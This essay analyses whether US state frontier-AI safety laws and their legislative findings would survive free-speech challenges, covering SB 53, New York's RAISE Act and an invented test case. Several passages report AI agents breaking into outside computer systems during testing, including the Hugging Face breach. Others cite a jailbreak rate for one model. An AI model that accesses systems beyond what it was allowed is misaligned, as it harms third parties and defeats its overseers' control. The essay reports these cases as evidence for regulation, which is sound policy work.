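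The other main document, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), includes a letter from the sponsors of SB 53 that matches the bill's four main parts to passages in the California Report. The letter is the clearest explanation in either analysis of why the bill imposes the duties it does. But the sponsors were outside groups, and no legislator adopted their letter as a finding.

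### The late amendments

On September 5, 2025, about a week before the final votes, legislators narrowed the bill. According to the Assembly committee's list of changes since it had last approved the bill, they removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and risk assessments of models that developers use internally became confidential.

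These changes reduce the burden on speech, which helps the state show that the law is narrowly tailored, but they also make it harder to show that the law works. Without audits, a published framework may be the developer's unverified account, and California must rely on whistleblowers and the ban on false statements to catch misleading frameworks.

Legislators also limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, so the law may not cover the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face. Finding (m) still describes the broader reporting system they had wanted, through which officials would learn about "emerging risks." A developer could cite the finding as evidence that the law does not achieve its own purpose.

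Parts of the legislative record describe the bill as it stood before it was amended. In the Senate floor analysis, Wiener's statement and the sponsors' letter both say developers will report incidents to the attorney general, although the amended bill sends the reports to the emergency services office. The letter also defends a power to update definitions, although legislators had removed that power. These errors weaken any claim that legislators carefully considered the final text, though they would not invalidate the law.

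The record contains one good reason for California to require what leading developers already do. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that competition could give companies "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs." This is the kind of predictive judgment *Turner* protects, and it justifies the requirement more convincingly than a vague complaint about inconsistent reports. The legislature did not include it in the findings.

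### New York's borrowed findings

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without findings. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) goes directly from the title to the definitions. The act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They had to publish a safety protocol, use appropriate safeguards, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

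A ban on releasing some models would have needed more justification than anything in SB 53, and New York had not written any down. Its lawyers would have had to rely on other material, such as *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, a New York State Senate press release from the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes. In it, he cited the International AI Safety Report and a warning from OpenAI that its latest model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create a known biological threat. A later release on the Senate's website linked to the California Report. This was reasonable evidence for 2025, but one senator's press release doesn't show what the legislature concluded.

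The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, objected in its *Memorandum in Opposition S6953A A6453A* that developers would have to predict "every hypothetical downstream use" of their models. The argument would have been promising in court, since the Supreme Court rejected a "purely hypothetical" justification in *NIFLA*.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), introduced on January 8, replaced nearly all of the Act with a version close to SB 53. It removed the release ban, adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, and added ten findings. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that New York had finalized the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

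New York's ten findings are mostly California's, with the state's name changed. Both legislatures declared that their own state leads the world in AI, and New York kept the reference to wildfire forecasting. More importantly, New York left out California's findings (c) and (o), the only two that named a source. It kept the finding of "concern" about catastrophic risks but also removed the examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, so its findings do not specify the kind of catastrophe the legislature had in mind.

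New York's law is somewhat easier to defend because it leaves out California's concession that smaller companies' models may become dangerous. New York also put its findings in the same bill as the new duties, so a developer could not easily dismiss the findings as a justification invented for a lawsuit.

A copied finding can still be valid. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court let Renton, a small city restricting adult theaters, rely on Seattle's experience instead of conducting its own study. New York could similarly rely on the California Report, and so could Illinois, whose SB 315 (2026) also combines safety frameworks with incident reporting. But Renton used another city's evidence, while New York copied another state's conclusions and left out the references to evidence. It would have helped if New York had added a short sentence adopting the California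 Report.

The borrowed findings are least useful where the two laws differ. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, another press release from the sponsor, Gounardes, presents the law as going further than California's. The New York law requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, but the legislature did not explain why 15 days would be too slow. None of the ten findings supports the rule in the later sections of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* that bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement identifying their major owners and pay a share of the program's costs.

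### Laws with no findings

Colorado's SB 24-205 shows how a developer might attack a law that has no findings. The 2024 law requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or approve for a loan. xAI challenged the law in April 2026, in *xAI v. Weiser*, and objected, among other things, to its lack of findings.

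The lack of formal findings is generally a weak objection to a law. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) that Congress does not normally have to make formal findings, although they can help a court understand its reasons. Congress also wrote no findings into the law that forced the sale of TikTok, and the justices unanimously upheld it using a committee report and other evidence. A state can also defend a law without findings if its record is good enough.

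The objection is stronger when the state's record is thin or contradictory. The TikTok committee report dealt with the same danger as the law. California's Assembly analysis covers many dangers that SB 53 does not address, and the findings help a judge see which ones the legislature was trying to prevent.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Main duties | Harm it targets | Findings about AI | Evidence named in them | Main weakness in court |
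|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Four | None | One tentative sentence about danger to justify strict duties |
| SB 53 (2025) | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Sixteen | The California Report and hearing testimony | No examples of what voluntary reports leave out |
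| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours, no release of unreasonably risky models | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None | None | A release ban with no stated justification |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Similar to SB 53, with reports within 72 hours and an ownership filing | Same as SB 53 | Ten | None | Copied conclusions, and no reason for the stricter duties |
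| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Discrimination in important decisions | None | None | The state must find its reasons elsewhere in the record |

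## A worked example: two AI safety duties tested in court

Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 that gives frontier developers two duties, and a developer asks a federal judge to block both before they take effect. The law and lawsuit are invented, but the evidence is real. The predictions about what the judge would do are guesses based on earlier cases.

Duty A requires a developer to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It resembles SB 53, but it counts a model's unauthorized access to someone else's computers as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt. Duty B forbids a developer from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act contained similar bans.

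### Duty A: publish a framework and report incidents

The developer would claim that Duty A compels it to speak. NetChoice (2026) has already made this argument to Tennessee legislators about a similar bill, calling safety plans "compelled expressions of corporate policy and judgment."

A judge would probably divide the duty, as the Ninth Circuit divided California's climate laws, and apply strict scrutiny only to the assessments of catastrophic risk. But the factual parts might not get an easier test. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) describes a partial dissent by Judge Mark Bennett, who would have blocked all the emissions reports. In his view, facts about a company do not become commercial speech just because investors might find them useful.

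The state should probably assert two interests, informing the public and preventing mass harm, in case the judge rejects one. Each needs its own evidence:

| Finding needed | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models could cause serious harm | AISI's simulated attacks, the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical | Any injury so far |
| Outsiders lack information about how developers manage the danger | Late or missing model reports in spring 2025, and OpenAI's unreported warning signs in 2026 | A systematic comparison of what developers publish |
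| Publishing a framework makes developers more careful | Anthropic's argument that competition tempts companies to cut back on safety | A study of AI developers |
| Officials can act on incident reports | Two organizations that Claude models broke into had not noticed | A duty on officials to warn the companies at risk |

The third finding is the hardest to support, because evidence that AI is dangerous does not prove that publication reduces the danger. A published framework helps only if someone outside the company notices a weakness and has enough influence to get it fixed, or if the developer improves its practices because it expects outsiders to look. Evidence about pathogens or hacking does not show that either happens.

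Developers making this argument can cite critics who want stronger laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions." Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and quotes Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough."

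In the climate case, California had the kind of evidence that AI safety laws lack. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges credited studies showing that emissions fell by about 7 to 8 percent when companies had to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AI safety frameworks. A state could compare developers' practices before and after SB 53, or companies above and below the law's revenue threshold. But there are only a few frontier developers, and nobody can count the catastrophes they avoided. The state would have to measure something more common, such as how often developers let outside experts test a model before its release.

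Incident reports are easier to justify, because an official who learns about a break-in can warn other possible victims. The law should tell officials to give those warnings. SB 53, in the copy published by AGORA, lets officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention warning private companies.

The developer would then propose less restrictive alternatives: the state could rely on voluntary frameworks or test the models itself. In the climate case, business groups similarly argued that California should estimate emissions itself. WilmerHale reports that the judges rejected this argument for companies' own emissions, where they applied intermediate scrutiny. The argument helped defeat the law under strict scrutiny, which the judges applied to suppliers' and customers' emissions. According to Morrison Foerster,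 they named state estimates as a less burdensome alternative to that requirement.

Another alternative would require a developer's directors to learn about the risks but not require the developer to publish them. National Law Review's *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow* argues that the law can require a board to know things even if the government cannot compel the company to disclose them. The state would answer that outsiders would still not know about the risks, and that the state can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. These answers are good if the state has proved that outsiders need the information.

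The risk assessments in the framework are the hardest part for the state to defend. They are the part most likely to face strict scrutiny, and the state has little evidence that publishing them changes what developers do.

### Duty B: do not release an unreasonably risky model

The developer would claim that releasing a model is a form of publishing, so Duty B is a prior restraint. It would probably add that "unreasonable risk" is too vague for a developer to know which models it may release. The state would answer that a model is a product, and that governments often keep dangerous products off the market.

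If the judge accepted the state's answer, rational basis review would apply and the state would need almost no evidence. If releasing a model is speech, the test might depend on how the model could cause harm. The judge might apply intermediate scrutiny to a ban aimed at models that break into computers on their own, because it concerns what a model does. A ban aimed at models that explain how to make a pathogen concerns what a model says, and the Supreme Court treated the ban on teaching specific skills in *Humanitarian Law Project* as content-based. The state might therefore succeed in defending the hacking ban but not the pathogen ban.

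The state's interest in preventing mass deaths would be easy to establish, but it would still need to support four findings:

| Finding needed | Best evidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some models could cause mass harm or help someone cause it | OpenAI's Critical classification, and Anthropic's judgment that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help make known weapons | These are the companies' own judgments, and neither estimates casualties |
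| The model adds much to what people can already do | Zhang's study, in which novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems | Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome |
| Safeguards on a released model are not enough | Astra gave in to 8.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden hacking help | Other filters may catch some of those requests |
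| Blocking the release would prevent the harm | People cannot misuse a model they cannot get, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded | Similar models may be available elsewhere |

The Hugging Face breach is some of the best evidence for Duty A, but it hardly supports Duty B. The attack happened during a test, so a ban on release would not have prevented it.

The developer would propose that the law let it release the model with stronger safeguards, or only to users it has checked, as OpenAI did with Astra's most advanced hacking features. Duty B already allows this, because a developer could release the model once its precautions made the risk reasonable. The state would do better to say so explicitly in the law than to rely on its lawyers to argue it in court.

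*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) suggests a narrower approach for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The state could exempt them in general and restrict them only after showing that they materially add to a specific risk and that milder rules would not be enough. Before imposing a restriction, the state would therefore have to make much of the case that strict scrutiny requires. This would also be slow, and people might already have downloaded the model by the time the state finished its case.

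Duty B's weakest point is the probability of harm, which nobody has reliably estimated. A judge needs some idea of that probability to decide whether a risk is unreasonable. Defining the limit as a test score would make the rule clearer, but newer models could make the test obsolete within months.

### How the result changes with the test

| Test | Duty A | Duty B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis review | The state wins, but a court is unlikely to use this test for a duty to speak | The state wins if releasing a model is not speech |
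| Zauderer review | The state probably wins on incident reports and descriptions of procedures; risk assessments may not qualify | Does not apply, because Duty B requires no disclosure |
| Central Hudson test | The state probably wins on the factual parts if it shows that voluntary reports leave gaps | Unlikely to apply, because a model is more than an advertisement |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The state probably wins on incident reports; the framework depends on evidence that publication helps | Uncertain; the state has a better chance on hacking than on biology |
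| Strict scrutiny | The state probably loses on risk assessments and might save incident reports | The state probably loses on current evidence |

Better evidence of danger would help Duty B more than Duty A. If a state could prove that a model would let a novice kill thousands of people, it would have little trouble explaining why keeping the model off the market helps, but it would still have to explain why publishing a framework helps. A legislature that can fund only one new study should therefore choose it based on the duty it wants to defend. Another laboratory trial with current models might be the best choice for Duty B, and a study of how developers respond to disclosure rules might be the best choice for Duty A.

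### Rewriting a weak finding

A legislature might defend the incident reports in Duty A with this finding:

> Artificial intelligence threatens the survival of humanity. Greater transparency is essential to protect the public.

The first sentence makes a much stronger claim about extinction than the state needs to justify Duty A. Under *Turner*, the state might have to defend that claim in court, even though it has much better evidence about hacking.

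Exaggerated findings also make a modest law look insincere, much as the exemption for relatives undercut California's warnings about video games in *Brown*. An analysis from the California Legislature describes SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach." A judge might ask why legislators who thought humanity was in danger would choose a light touch. If one finding is plainly exaggerated, the judge may also be more suspicious of the others.

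A better finding would be longer and claim less:

> AI models can break into outside computer systems without being told to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, according to reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published in August. A similar intrusion into a hospital or water system could kill people. The July intrusion injured no one, and OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have caught or blocked it. OpenAI staff noticed forbidden internet access about six weeks before the attack, but state law did not clearly require them to report it. A report within 15 days would have given officials time to warn possible targets and other developers.

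This version identifies unauthorized hacking as the danger and describes how it could lead to deaths. It dates the event and its sources so that a judge can check them. It also includes the main opposing evidence. The last two sentences explain why this particular duty would help, which the original finding did not explain.

The sentence about hospitals and water systems is the weakest, because it rests on an inference from the harm that occurred to a much greater one. AISI's Cooling Tower exercise, in which a model attacked a simulated system that runs physical equipment, offers some support. That would probably make the inference reasonable under *Turner*, but strict scrutiny would require more. The finding also doesn't support the rest of Duty A, because it gives no reason to require publishing a safety framework.

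The legislature could add that OpenAI itself wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls.

However, a careful drafter would not call this a reversal. Engadget writes that OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill was not introduced until January 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) points out that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Newsom did not mention SB 53 by name, and describes a change of emphasis. If a legislative finding claimed a reversal, the developer could easily correct it in court.

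### Drafting practices and their costs

Separate findings for each duty help a judge match the evidence to the rule, and they may help the rest of a law survive if a court strikes down one part. A severability clause, which says that the rest survives, may not be enough. California's SB 253 has one, and a court must still decide whether the rest of that law can stand. SB 53 has a similar clause, and separate findings would be further evidence that each duty can stand alone. But every finding also gives the challenger another statement to attack. Late amendments can leave a finding describing a duty that no longer exists, so someone has to check every finding in the last days of the session.

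Sworn testimony from both sides would improve on the usual lists of supporters and opponents. The California Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic in support, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress against, and three other business groups opposed unless legislators amended the bill. Staff added that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. A judge can learn from these lists who disagreed, but not what evidence they had. If legislators question both sides under oath, the state can argue that the legislators weighed the conflicting evidence themselves, as Congress did in *Turner*.

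Hearings like that take time, and company employees may decline to appear or say only what their lawyers have approved. The challenger could also use the opponents' testimony. Independent witnesses can be hard to find, since many experts move between research groups and AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group, as now working at Anthropic. If he testified for the state, a rival developer would probably bring up that job.

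Legislators should also record why they rejected other approaches. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that critics called this requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. If a committee had examined those objections and accepted them in writing, the state would have part of an answer when a judge asked why it required disclosure instead of imposing direct safety rules.

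Legislators often drop a provision because the bill would not pass with it. A committee that invents a technical reason may have to defend it against emails showing the political one. Written reasons also give challengers a list of alternatives to argue for. Writing down the reasons is probably still worth the risk, as Massachusetts's loss in *McCullen* suggests.

Legislators and their staff should handle supporters' statements carefully because opponents will quote them. Legal Newsline's *Court puts half of CA biz emissions reporting regime on hold* (2025), which favors the challengers, reports that business groups challenging the climate laws cited public statements by supporters who wanted to "embarrass" companies. Staff can put supporters' arguments in a clearly labeled section, and legislators can state their own purpose in the findings. They should not edit supporters' letters to make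 them safer, because that would make the record less honest. They also cannot control what a supporter says at a rally.

The duty's wording can reduce the same risk. In *X Corp.*, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the Ninth Circuit objected that companies had to "recast" their practices "in language prescribed by the State." Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. Duty A could let developers describe their tests in their own terms, though this would make their frameworks harder to compare.

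Scheduled reviews let a legislature correct a law as the technology changes. Weil and colleagues note that the final SB 1047 allowed its definitions to be updated only for inflation. A fixed threshold for computing power could eventually cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones that use less. But frequent changes make it harder for companies to plan, an agency may extend the law too far, and state staff may lack the expertise to revise it. The proposed remedies are a predictable schedule, access to experts, and a clause limiting how far updates may go. If a review finds that a law isn't working and the legislature does nothing, a challenger could use the state's own report against it.

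### The evidence SB 53 will produce

Ziosi describes SB 53 as a law designed to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Starting January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must produce a similar summary of whistleblower reports.

These summaries could help the state show that dangerous incidents happen and that officials learned about them only because the law required a report. But the summaries must combine the reports, remove identifying details, and leave out information that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, removing enough detail to hide a company's identity may also remove what a judge would need to understand the incident.

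The state's lawyers might therefore want the original reports. SB 53 exempts them from public records requests, but that exemption does not by itself prevent their use in a lawsuit, and the state could ask the judge to seal them. Developers must also keep for five years the unredacted information behind their published documents, so the state might obtain it through discovery, though possibly not before the court rules on a preliminary injunction.

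In its yearly review, the Department of Technology has to make recommendations about only three definitions: "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." These determine which models and companies the law covers. The department must consider recent evidence and consult academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies. It does not have to assess whether safety frameworks reduce risk, or whether "critical safety incident" should include a break-in that hurts nobody.

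Legislators could fix this by asking the department to study how developers' practices have changed since the law took effect and what officials did with the incident reports. The department might find little improvement, which would be useful to know but could make the law harder to defend in court.

SB 53's narrow definition of an incident could cause the state trouble sooner, because the first summary may report very few incidents or none. A developer would cite a count of zero as evidence that the danger is slight, and the state would have to explain that the law may not count an event like the Hugging Face breach.
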